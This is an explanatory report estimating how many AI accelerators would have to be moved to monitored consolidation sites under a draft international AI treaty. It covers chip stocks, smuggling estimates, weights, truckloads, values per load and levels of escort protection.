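# Scale and Cost of Escorting the World's AI Accelerators to Consolidation Sites

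## What it means to escort AI chips to consolidation sites

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known kind, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Developing the most advanced AI models takes thousands of these chips, and only a handful of companies can make the chips, so most proposals for international limits on AI start with the hardware. The strictest proposals would gather a country's AI chips into a limited number of declared, monitored facilities, called consolidation sites. Chips in use elsewhere would have to be moved there, mostly by truck, and the other countries in the agreement would want to know that every chip arrived.

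Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found chip consolidation in only one, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the treaty's full text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. The treaty is still the natural worked example because it is specific enough to base calculations on.

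### Why anyone would move an installed chip

Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps in a computation) and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Neither country would rely on the other's assurance that it was complying.

Chips that reliably reported their own activity could stay where they are. Scher and colleagues consider current chips too insecure for that when the owner may be a government, and an owner can always decline a firmware update. They expect adequate on-chip mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop, and retrofitting existing chips to take a year or two more. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that the tools were still not ready in December 2026. David expects that a treaty to pause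 training today would mean shutting down data centres and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes the low-tech method, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. This is practical for a few hundred buildings but impractical for tens of thousands. Article V of the draft therefore forbids countries to spread their chips over more locations than inspectors can monitor, and suggests that a team should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an international airport. Chips gathered in fewer places are also easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement.

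Under this plan, companies and other owners still own their chips and continue to use them remotely for permitted work, much as cloud customers do. The chips therefore have to arrive in working order. Each country gathers the chips within its own jurisdiction, so most journeys would be domestic.

### The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which the draft puts at 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network.

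Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building total exactly 16 H100e, so the rule does not cover them. Adding a third brings all three under the rule. A single server with newer chips can also exceed 16 H100e. For example, a server with eight Nvidia B200s does, because each B200 counts as slightly more than two H100e.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100e. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24, so somebody with a cluster just under the limit could do small experiments but would find a banned training run impractical. The limit would also affect few hobbyists, since sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025 and very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find. The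 draft still allows for a later cut to 8 H100e, the limit that *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) used a few months earlier.

The price works out to roughly $31,000 per chip. Scher put eight H100-equivalents at $200,000 to $300,000, or $25,000 to $37,500 each, while Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives $40,000 for a single H100, or $640,000 for sixteen. Half a million dollars is a reasonable round estimate for the smallest group of new H100s that the rule would cover. Used or older chips would sell for less.

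A higher threshold would spare many small owners and require many fewer trucks, but it would also leave more small clusters that an evader could combine. At the speed assumed above, a single cluster of sixteen H100s would need a thousand years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. However, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a simulation in which an evader trains one model across many small, unregistered groups of chips linked over the internet, and passes 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware.

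For this reason, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) has since extended the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. It estimates that the change nearly doubles an evader's costs. The change can only increase the number of clusters that countries must register, and some of the added clusters would have to move.

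### Most large data centres would stay where they are

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require moving far fewer than the world's roughly 20 million AI chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100e could become monitored facilities in place, under their existing owners, provided that inspectors can install the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Physical moves are mainly for clusters below 1,000 H100e, which have to go into a manageable number of secure sites.

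Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centres, so most of it might never need to be moved. The rest is still worth guarding because, Barnett adds, the danger to an agreement depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, and a small share of a very large stock may be enough for a big unmonitored training run.

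The rule has soft edges, and all of them could add trucks:

- Data centres between 1,000 and 10,000 H100e fall into a gap. The draft neither says that they may stay nor that they must move.
- A large data centre that inspectors cannot secure loses its exemption, and its chips have to go elsewhere. Some large sites near cities might also have to relocate eventually.
- The Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that the draft would create, may ask a country to consolidate further if its chips remain in too many places.
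- Countries should try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. Taken strictly, this could force moves out of mixed data centres, though Scher and colleagues say that the separation is not essential.

The small clusters most likely to need trucking to a consolidation site are also the hardest for inspectors to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that data centres remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that. An installation of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with no conspicuous cooling equipment outside. A government can therefore leave small clusters undeclared more easily than large ones, and an escort protects only chips that someone has already found.

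### From chips to convoys

Installed accelerators rarely travel one at a time. A server is a box that typically holds eight of them. Nvidia's HGX H100, for example, holds eight and counts as 8 H100e. Newer systems fill a whole cabinet, or rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, each equal to two or more H100e, so it counts as at least 144 H100e, nine times the threshold. A tray is a removable unit of such a rack, and each compute tray in the GB200 NVL72 holds four accelerators. Movers can take the rack whole or remove the trays and pack them separately.

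Suppose a university has 40 eight-chip H100 servers (320 H100e), which fill two truck trailers. A load is what one trailer carries on one trip, so the university has two loads. They are one consignment because they leave together for the same consolidation site. If the two trucks drive together with escort vehicles, the group is a convoy. One loaded truck with a single escort car is also a convoy.

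### Four levels of protection

Four things can go wrong in transit. Thieves can take the chips. Chips can go missing through carelessness or bad records. Somebody can swap working chips for broken or cheaper ones so that the count still matches on arrival. And the government that signed the agreement can divert its own chips to a hidden data centre.

Chips are in demand outside official channels, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the fewer chips a violation requires, the more useful it is for a violator to acquire them during transport.

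Protection against these risks comes in roughly four grades, in rising order of cost. The ratings below are judgements based on how each method works, because nobody has tried them on a chip consolidation.

| Level | What it adds | Theft | Loss | Substitution | Diversion by the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary freight | Locked trailer, shipping papers, insurance | Deters opportunists | Shows up if the receiver counts | Little protection | None |
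| Sealed and tracked freight | Numbered seals, live location, serial numbers checked at both ends | Raises an alarm | Strong | Strong if the receiver also tests the chips | Weak if the state runs the tracking |
| Unarmed or inspector escort | An observer who stays with the load | A witness who can call the police | Strong | Strong | Exposes it, cannot prevent it |
| Armed convoy | Armed guards in their own vehicles for the whole journey | Stops most attackers | Strong | Strong only with checks at both ends | None if the guards work for that state |

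Insurance is less useful here than in ordinary commerce. It compensates the owner of a stolen rack, but the rack's 144 H100e are still missing, and the other countries in the agreement care about the chips, not the owner's financial loss.

Seals and serial numbers are cheap, and they should work better for consolidation than similar measures do for export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that auditors trace a random sample of exported chips through contracts, shipping manifests and intake records, because following every chip through several jurisdictions and layers of resellers is not feasible. A move to a consolidation site, however, has one known owner, one origin and one destination. The draft also requires a register of covered clusters, with serial numbers where available, so staff at the receiving dock could check every unit. It counts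 broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction, so that owners can't remove working chips from the register by reporting them as scrap.

An armed escort is a group of guards with weapons and their own vehicles who travel with the cargo for the whole journey to protect it from robbers. The guards would almost certainly belong to the host country, since the United States and China are very unlikely to allow each other's armed officers on their roads. If the host government is itself suspected of diverting chips, its guards offer no reassurance and may even help with the diversion. In that case, a foreign inspector with a phone and a list of serial numbers is more useful. The most sensitive shipments should probably have both armed guards and a foreign inspector.

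The draft by Scher and colleagues would require countries to give at least 14 days' notice of a transfer and wait for approval from the Coalition Technical Body, which can demand custody records and give inspectors the chance to watch. International inspectors would accompany all major transfers during consolidation. Neither Article V nor the appendix on consolidation mentions armed guards, so armed escort is an addition to the plan, and its cost must be justified. The notice period is a mild argument for it, because more people will know in advance when a truck carrying valuable chips will leave.

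### The evidence for an estimate

No one appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost to escort AI chips to consolidation sites at any of these levels. The draft specifies who must approve a transfer and who may watch it, but Article V and its appendix don't include a budget or the number of trucks or guards. An estimate therefore has to be based on records made for other purposes.

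Sales and ownership data give the number of chips and some idea of who holds them. Manufacturers' specifications give weights and dimensions, which can be used to work out the number of loads. The closest evidence for the cost of armed guards on the road is the budgets and workloads of government services that move nuclear weapons and materials, above all the US Office of Secure Transportation. Past removals of chemical weapons show what it took to clear dangerous goods from many places under international observation and against a deadline. None of these records show how many chips are in clusters small enough that they would have to be moved, so that number has to rest partly on assumption.

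## How many accelerators exist and how many would have to move

Chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI accelerators by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Sales have grown since, and the stock in December 2026 is probably about 35 million. Nearly all public evidence on the number of AI chips comes from the datasets of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware, data and money behind AI. A mistake in its models would therefore affect any estimate of the trucks or guards needed.

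An agreement could require moving anywhere from under 2 million accelerators to all 35 million, depending on its rule for which ones must move. The choice of rule matters far more than the likely error in the count.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Most chip designers do not publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware each quarter, and this totaled $111 billion between February and October 2025. Epoch AI splits that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, mostly using executives' comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price. The result is sensitive to that price. The roughly $126 billion that Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the H100 and H200, would equal 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

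Nvidia's shipment figures offer a check on Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it is about 15% too low on Blackwell. That error is tolerable for estimating the number of truckloads.

The evidence on other makers is thinner. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on Amazon's disclosure about one chip, the Trainium2, for its Amazon figures, and on analysts' estimates for Huawei. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals where it can, and most run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central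 estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures, which have no intervals.

Epoch AI later found that its Nvidia model had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which lowered its unit count.

The data omits several kinds of chip and may include chips that are no longer in use. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, but it never subtracts retired chips. This has little effect on the total, because only about 3.2 million of the chips in its table date from before 2024. Even if owners had scrapped all of them, today's stock would be less than a tenth smaller.

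It is harder to estimate how many chips the data miss. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so older chips are absent. Epoch AI excludes gaming GPUs and rounds sales of some lower-grade data-centre cards down to zero. It also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though it notes that these two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. Old and low-grade chips add little to the world's computing capacity, but they would still take up space in trucks.

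### Chips and H100-equivalents

The entries in Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table add up to 20.7 million chips, or 18.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Nvidia and Google figures run to about October 2025, the AMD figures to September, and the Amazon and Huawei figures to the end of 2025.

| Maker | Chips (millions) | Share of chips | H100e (millions) | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
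| Nvidia | 9.5 | 46% | 11.4 | 63% |
| Google | 5.7 | 27% | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 17% | 1.9 | 10% |
| Huawei | 1.3 | 6% | 0.7 | 4% |
| AMD | 0.8 | 4% | 1.0 | 6% |
| All five | 20.7 | 100% | 18.1 | 100% |

The two totals are close only because weak chips and strong chips happen to cancel out. Google's TPU v5e, an economy model, counts as 0.2 H100e, while Nvidia's B300 counts as 2.5. Google acquired 2.4 million v5es, which add up to less than half a million H100e. Nvidia's 0.9 million B300s add up to 2.4 million H100e.

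Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the draft agreement uses 16-bit. This rarely changes the ratio between two chips, since most chips run about twice as fast when the precision halves. Epoch AI rates the B200 at 2.5 H100e, somewhat above the just over two for a B200 in an ordinary server, because most B200s ship in rack systems rated about 10% faster.

The number of chips matters for planning transport, but the danger of losing a truck depends on the H100e it carries. A threshold set in H100e also lets some owners keep far more chips than others. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market under American export controls, counts as only 0.15 H100e. An owner could therefore keep thirteen eight-chip H20 servers, 104 chips in all, without passing the threshold that a single B200 server exceeds.

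China has many low-capacity chips. Huawei's chips and the models Nvidia made for China make up 14% of the chips in the table but only 6% of the capacity, so China would have to load more than twice as many chips per unit of capacity as the world average.

### The stock in December 2026

Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a revision of the sales data, dated 24 November 2026, and several growth figures from the same autumn. Two of the growth figures allow a rough update.

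The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI put total sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100e, so the same growth over 2026 would bring the total to about 52 million. The capacity sold each quarter has also been doubling every nine months since 2024, which is about 2.5-fold growth per year. Sales in 2025 came to roughly 13 million H100e, so at that rate 2026 should add some 33 million, for a total of about 53 million. A round figure of 50 million H100e is precise enough, though the two methods share most of their data, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

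Converting this figure into a number of chips requires an assumption about how powerful the new chips are. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, or 2.5 H100e each. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about the same capacity, and Amazon's Trainium2 has much less. If the average chip sold in 2026 has between 2 and 2.5 H100e, buyers received 13 to 17 million chips that year. Adding the 20 to 22 million sold earlier gives a total of 33 to 39 million. The central estimate of 35 million falls within this range, but Epoch AI's intervals are wide enough that the true number could plausibly be anywhere between 25 and 45 million.

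Some of these chips are not yet running. Sellers count a chip when they deliver it, often to a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months after that. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were operating at the end of 2025, assuming a three-month lag. This lag would help a consolidation plan, because chips still in their crates can go straight to a consolidation site.

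### What two years of growth would add

The stock of accelerators would grow much larger during a two-year plan that started in January 2027, unless the agreement also held back production. If sales of computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold per year, the world would have more than 300 million H100e by the end of 2028, six times as many as now.

The number of chips would grow far more slowly. Epoch AI's table shows quarterly sales rising from 1.4 million to 3.9 million H100e between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, while the number of chips rose only 20%, from 2.25 million to 2.7 million. Google received about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025. Broadcom shipped only slightly more a year later, but that later batch had two and a half times the capacity. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will probably continue the trend. Epoch AI noted in October 2026 that Nvidia had begun shipping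 Rubin chips but had not yet reported any sales of them.

If the world kept buying about 15 million chips per year, the stock would reach 65 million by the end of 2028. With 20% annual growth in the number of chips, it would reach about 75 million. Either way, the number of chips to move would roughly double. Moving today's entire stock in two years would require moving 48,000 chips a day, while factories shipped at least 41,000 new ones a day.

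New chips are easier to consolidate than installed ones. Nobody has to unplug them first, and they come from a few factories, with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC making nearly all of the most advanced ones, so an agreement could direct them to approved sites from the start. They would still need protection on the way, which adds to the guards' work.

### Where the chips are

Using customs records and domestic production figures, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips made there), and the remaining 18% elsewhere. Most of the trucking would therefore be in the United States. If every chip moved, the American share could be around 25 million, though probably a little lower because the United States has the newer and more powerful chips.

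Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These shares don't show how large the companies' sites are or where they are. Amazon can have a million chips on one campus and a few hundred in a building near a city, and both count towards its share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that a company based in one country may build data centres in another, as the big American cloud companies often do.

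In a separate project, Epoch AI maps individual data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September 2026 the map covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity. By late November it covered 99 sites. The five largest have about 4.9 million H100e combined, including nearly 1.5 million at the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

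Epoch AI put the coverage at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the number of chips at the mapped sites and the world total are both estimates. For most sites, Epoch AI has to infer the number of chips from the power supply or from the fans on the roof. The site data roughly fit the sales data. If all the mapped sites had as many H100e per megawatt as the five largest, they would hold about 17 million H100e, which at 46% coverage implies about 37 million installed worldwide. That is plausible given a year-end sales total of 50 million, since some of the chips sold were still awaiting installation.

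Some of the other 54% is in larger clusters. Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first, mostly in the United States, and largely ignores data centres that opened before 2024. It warns that its map is missing many sites below 100 megawatts. The draft agreement lets chips stay in place at 10,000 H100e, which need about 9 megawatts with current hardware, so a data centre could be ten times that size and still not be on the map.

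Coverage of China is particularly poor. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the sites Epoch AI has studied closely, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or around 100,000 H100e. That is still far too large for anyone to move under the draft.

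### Smuggled chips

Some of the chips in China were smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These were about 466,000 chips, and they made up 3% of the world's capacity at the time and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI combined two methods to make the estimate. The first adds up known cases of diversion, such as the indictment of Supermicro employees accused of sending $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware to a front company. These cases total nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI then scales this up for undetected cases, assuming that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, and gets a median of 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips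 each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000 H100e. The detection rate is mostly guesswork, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%, and it accounts for much of the width of the final interval.

Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, while Epoch AI's figure is 169,000.

The 35 million already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them before they disappeared and the sales data include them. Smuggling changes only where the chips are, but that would change China's share of the work. Including smuggled chips raises China's share of the late-2025 stock from 14% to about 17%.

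They may also be unusually scattered. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is 25 to 40 servers and well within the range that the draft would consolidate. The buyers have spent years hiding these servers from American investigators and may be slow to declare them to international ones. Dealing in such chips is legal within China, though, so if the Chinese government wanted to find them, it could start by asking the dealers.

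### Three scenarios

These data do not determine how many chips would move, so the estimates of loads and guards use three scenarios. The percentages are shares of chips, not of H100e.

| Scenario | What moves | Share of chips | Stock of late 2025 | Stock of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full move | Every AI chip | 100% | 20 million | 35 million |
| Hundred-site move | Chips outside the hundred or so largest data centres | 60% | 12 million | 21 million |
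| Small-cluster move | Chips in clusters below 1,000 H100e | 5% | 1 million | 1.75 million |

The December 2026 column is the right one for a plan that starts now. The late-2025 column is based on firmer data and serves as a low case.

Moving every accelerator is an upper bound, and no published proposal requires it. It would mean emptying Colossus 2 and every other giant data centre, presumably because the inspecting countries did not trust the buildings. It would also mean moving chips held in groups too small for the draft to cover.

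In the hundred-site move, inspectors can handle only about a hundred locations worldwide, and all other chips have to go to one of them or to a new site. The mapped data centres are a fair stand-in for the hundred largest, and they have about 46% of capacity, which leaves 54% outside. The share of chips outside must be higher, because nearly all the mapped sites opened in 2024 or later and hold newer, more powerful chips. The 60% used here for that share is a rounded guess, and Epoch AI's interval for coverage means it could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. This scenario is much stricter than the draft agreement, because it would move the chips out of many data centres with well over 10,000 H100e.

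The small-cluster move is closest to what Scher and colleagues propose. It leaves out the data centres between 1,000 and 10,000 H100e, for which the draft has no clear rule. Including them could easily double or triple the number of chips to be moved.

The 5% estimate is the weakest number of all, because nobody has measured the share of chips in small clusters. Ownership data can only narrow it down. Google and Amazon design more than two-fifths of the world's AI chips and keep nearly all of them in their own data centres. The five biggest owners have 71% of the capacity. If the Chinese share is about 10% and xAI (now part of SpaceX) had about 3% at the end of 2025, roughly 16% is left for everybody else, including smaller cloud companies, governments, universities and ordinary businesses. Some of these, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, run very large sites. If a third of the 16% is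 in clusters below 1,000 H100e, the result is about 5%. A tenth would give about 2%. Reaching 15% would require half of all the capacity outside the big five to be in small clusters, which seems high but not absurd, especially as small owners tend to have older chips and therefore more of them per H100e. The plausible range is therefore 2% to 15%, or 700,000 to about 5 million chips.

The number of places to collect from is even less certain. Spread across clusters averaging 500 chips, 1.75 million chips would be in 3,500 clusters, or 17,500 if the average were 100. Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters does little to narrow this range because it has just over 500 entries and concentrates on large facilities.

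Private companies probably hold better data. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most Nvidia servers. According to a 2023 article cited by Epoch AI, the servers Nvidia packages itself accounted for only about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia may therefore not know who ended up with a given chip, but the assembler should know where it sent the server. A government planning a consolidation could require the assemblers to hand over their delivery records. These would miss resold and smuggled servers, but they would replace the 5% with an actual count.

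## Weight, number of loads and value per load

A million AI accelerators would fill between 450 and 1,160 truck trailers, depending on how far the movers take the equipment apart. At those rates, the 35 million now in the world would make 16,000 to 41,000 loads. A trailer of Nvidia's current racks is worth about $37 million, while a trailer of Amazon's chips is worth less than $10 million.

The weights of Nvidia systems below come from manufacturers, and the trailer and aircraft limits are typical for the freight industry. The weights of crates, bare modules and other companies' chips are assumptions.

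### Weight per accelerator

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack weighs about 3,300 pounds (1,500 kg) with its coolant, according to the server maker HPE. That is 21 kg for each of its 72 GPUs, but most of the weight is supporting equipment. In Lenovo's version, a compute tray with four GPUs weighs 29 kg, so the rack's 18 compute trays weigh about 520 kg. Nine switch trays, which connect the GPUs, add 153 kg, and the empty cabinet adds 185 kg. The remaining 600 kg or so is mostly power supplies, pipes, cables and coolant. This breakdown is approximate because it mixes two makers' versions of the rack.

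Eight-GPU servers are in between. Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* list one at about 90 kg with H100s and 92 kg with B200s, or just over 11 kg per GPU.

| What travels | Weight | Accelerators | Weight per accelerator | Tonnes per million | Loads per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NVL72 rack | 1,500 kg | 72 | 21 kg | 20,800 | 1,160 |
| Eight-GPU H100 server | 90 kg | 8 | 11 kg | 11,250 | 700 |
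| NVL72 compute tray | 29 kg | 4 | 7 kg | 7,250 | 450 |
| Bare module | 2 kg (assumed) | 1 | 2 kg | 2,000 | 125 |

The last row is there mainly to show how small the chips themselves are. Removing them from a modern tray is skilled repair work, because each pair of GPUs in a GB300 tray shares a motherboard with a processor that Nvidia solders in place, and liquid-cooled metal plates cover the chips. A trailer of bare B300 modules would also hold about 8,000 chips worth more than $340 million, which seems too much value to risk in one load.

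### What fits in a trailer

Trucks on American interstate highways can weigh at most 80,000 pounds, which leaves about 20 tonnes for cargo in an ordinary 53-foot trailer. Twelve NVL72 racks weigh 18 tonnes. If each rack's crate adds 150 kg, the total is 19.8 tonnes, so twelve is about the maximum. A trailer with a heavy tail lift might carry only ten or eleven.

Floor space is less of a constraint. Supermicro lists a footprint of 600 by 1,068 mm for its GB200 version of the rack, and 24 crates measuring 0.9 by 1.3 metres would fit on the trailer floor. Height can be a problem. The door of a typical trailer is about 2.7 metres high, and the rack is 2.24 metres tall in Supermicro's version, 2.29 in Lenovo's and 2.50 in HPE's. HPE's rack would have almost no clearance on a shipping pallet.

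Each trailer of servers or trays is assumed to carry 16 tonnes of equipment and 4 tonnes of packing. That allows 177 eight-GPU servers or 551 compute trays, with about 7 kg of packing for each tray. Loose trays would not survive the trip, so they would need reusable padded frames or individual packaging similar to what Lenovo already uses for the spare trays it sells.

European trucks can carry about 24 tonnes, enough for 14 racks in similar crates. Since most of the chips are in the United States, American limits are the better basis for a world estimate.

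These volumes are ordinary for the industry. Jon Peddie Research's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* reports that Nvidia was delivering over 1,000 racks a week in mid-2025. At twelve racks per trailer, that would be 83 loads a week, and at that rate a million GPUs would take 14 weeks. Freight companies can handle the weight, but those deliveries were new racks from a few factories, whereas consolidation would mean collecting used equipment from many places.

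Aircraft could help with remote sites. A large freighter such as the Boeing 777F carries about 100 tonnes, or 60 crated racks, so a million GPUs would need some 230 flights, each carrying about $186 million in chips. Upright racks are too tall for the hold of a passenger plane, but boxed trays would fit. Flying would reduce the time on the road, but trucks would still have to carry everything to and from the airport.

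### Lighter chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei

Nvidia makes fewer than half of the world's accelerators, and applying the weight of an NVL72 rack to every chip would greatly overstate the total. The weight of other accelerators can be estimated from their power consumption, since chips that draw more power need heavier power supplies and cooling. An H100 server weighs 16 kg per kilowatt of GPU power, and a GB300 rack weighs 15 kg per kilowatt. Two examples are limited evidence, but the similar ratios give the method some support because the two systems are built so differently.

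At 15 kg per kilowatt, a complete system would weigh about 7.5 kg per chip with Amazon's Trainium2 and 10.5 kg with Huawei's Ascend 910C. Google's TPUs would range from 2.6 kg for the old v4i to 14 kg for the v7. The rule probably underestimates the weight per chip for the smallest chips, because their servers still need a case and an ordinary processor.

Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table lists a maximum power draw for nearly all the chips it counts. The average is about 600 watts, which implies 9 kg per chip. Chips sold in 2026 draw more power, and a reasonable guess for their average is 1,000 watts, or 15 kg. The whole stock of 35 million chips would then average about 12 kg each and weigh about 420,000 tonnes in total. At 16 tonnes per trailer, that is 750 loads per million chips.

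The mix is still changing. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Broadcom-made TPUs rose about 65% in the third quarter of 2026. More TPUs would lower the average weight, at least compared with buying only Nvidia racks, but Nvidia's Rubin racks could raise it. If a Rubin chip needs a third more power than a B300 and the 15 kg rule holds, a 72-chip rack will weigh 2 tonnes and only nine will fit in a trailer. A million chips would then take about 1,500 loads, which is above the top of the range used here, although each chip would do far more computing.

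### Loads in the three scenarios

The low case below assumes that movers strip every system down to compute trays or their equivalent. The central case uses the 12 kg average for complete systems, and the high case treats every chip as part of a full NVL72 rack. All three assume full trailers and the December 2026 stock.

| Scenario | Chips | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full move | 35 million | 16,000 | 26,000 | 41,000 |
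| Hundred-site move | 21 million | 9,500 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| Small-cluster move | 1.75 million | 800 | 1,300 | 2,000 |

The ranges cover only uncertainty about packing and weight. The stock could plausibly be 25 to 45 million chips, which would widen the range for a full move to between 11,000 and 52,000 loads.

Weight is the wrong measure for small clusters because they don't fill a truck. Three H100 servers exceed the draft agreement's threshold, but together they weigh only 270 kg and would fit in a van. A cluster of 500 H100s weighs 5.6 tonnes and takes up about a third of a trailer. The university described earlier would need only one truck for its 40 servers, not the two used there for illustration.

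Moving 1.75 million chips from 3,500 clusters would therefore take about 3,500 trips if each cluster had its own truck, nearly three times the table's central estimate of 1,300. If clusters averaged 100 chips, there would be 17,500 trips, mostly in small trucks or vans. A truck could collect from several owners on one trip, but it would make more stops with valuable cargo on board, and a delay at one building would delay the later pickups. 3,500 loads is a better central figure for planning.

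The two larger scenarios have less of this problem. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators would fill seven or more trailers even if it held only ordinary eight-GPU servers, so a half-empty last trailer makes little difference.

### The price of a chip and a rack

Buyers rarely disclose what they pay, so most prices are analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compiles many of them. The best evidence is for the Hopper generation. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million of these chips, or $25,000 each, though both numbers look rounded. Epoch AI's sales table uses the same price for the H100, $37,000 for the B200 and $43,000 for the B300.

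Analysts' price estimates for a GB200 NVL72 rack range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. HSBC estimates $3 million for the newer GB300 version, while Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack. Apple was a fairly small customer in this market, so the biggest cloud companies probably paid less.

The HSBC figure is slightly below $3.1 million, the price of 72 B300s at $43,000 each. The chips can't really cost more than the rack that contains them. Epoch AI derives its Blackwell prices largely from rack prices, after allowing for networking equipment, and the sources disagree by more than that allowance. Adding a large server premium to the $43,000 would therefore count some of the same equipment twice. Older systems do carry a large premium. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000 and the whole server about $270,000,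 or 38% more.

Google and Amazon get their chips much more cheaply because they design them in-house and pay partners to manufacture them. Epoch AI estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000 and a TPU v7 costs Google about $12,000. An outside buyer would pay more.

### The value of one load

At these prices, twelve GB300 racks hold $37 million in chips. At rack prices, they are worth $36 million to $48 million. A trailer of GB300 compute trays holds two and a half times as many GPUs, so it is worth about $95 million.

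| Load | Accelerators | Price per chip | Chip value | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB300 racks | 864 | $43,000 | $37 million | 2,200 |
| 551 GB300 compute trays | 2,204 | $43,000 | $95 million | 5,600 |
| 177 H100 servers | 1,416 | $25,000 | $35 million | 1,400 |
| 177 H20 servers | 1,416 | $12,000 | $17 million | 210 |
| TPU v7 systems | 1,100 | $12,000 | $13 million | 2,600 |
| Trainium2 systems | 2,100 | $4,000 | $8.5 million | 1,400 |

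The H20 row assumes H20 servers weigh the same as H100 servers, and the last two rows use the 15 kg rule. Prices are for new chips. A used H100 is worth less than $25,000 to anyone who can buy newer hardware, since the same amount of 8-bit computing capacity costs about $17,000 when bought as part of a B300.

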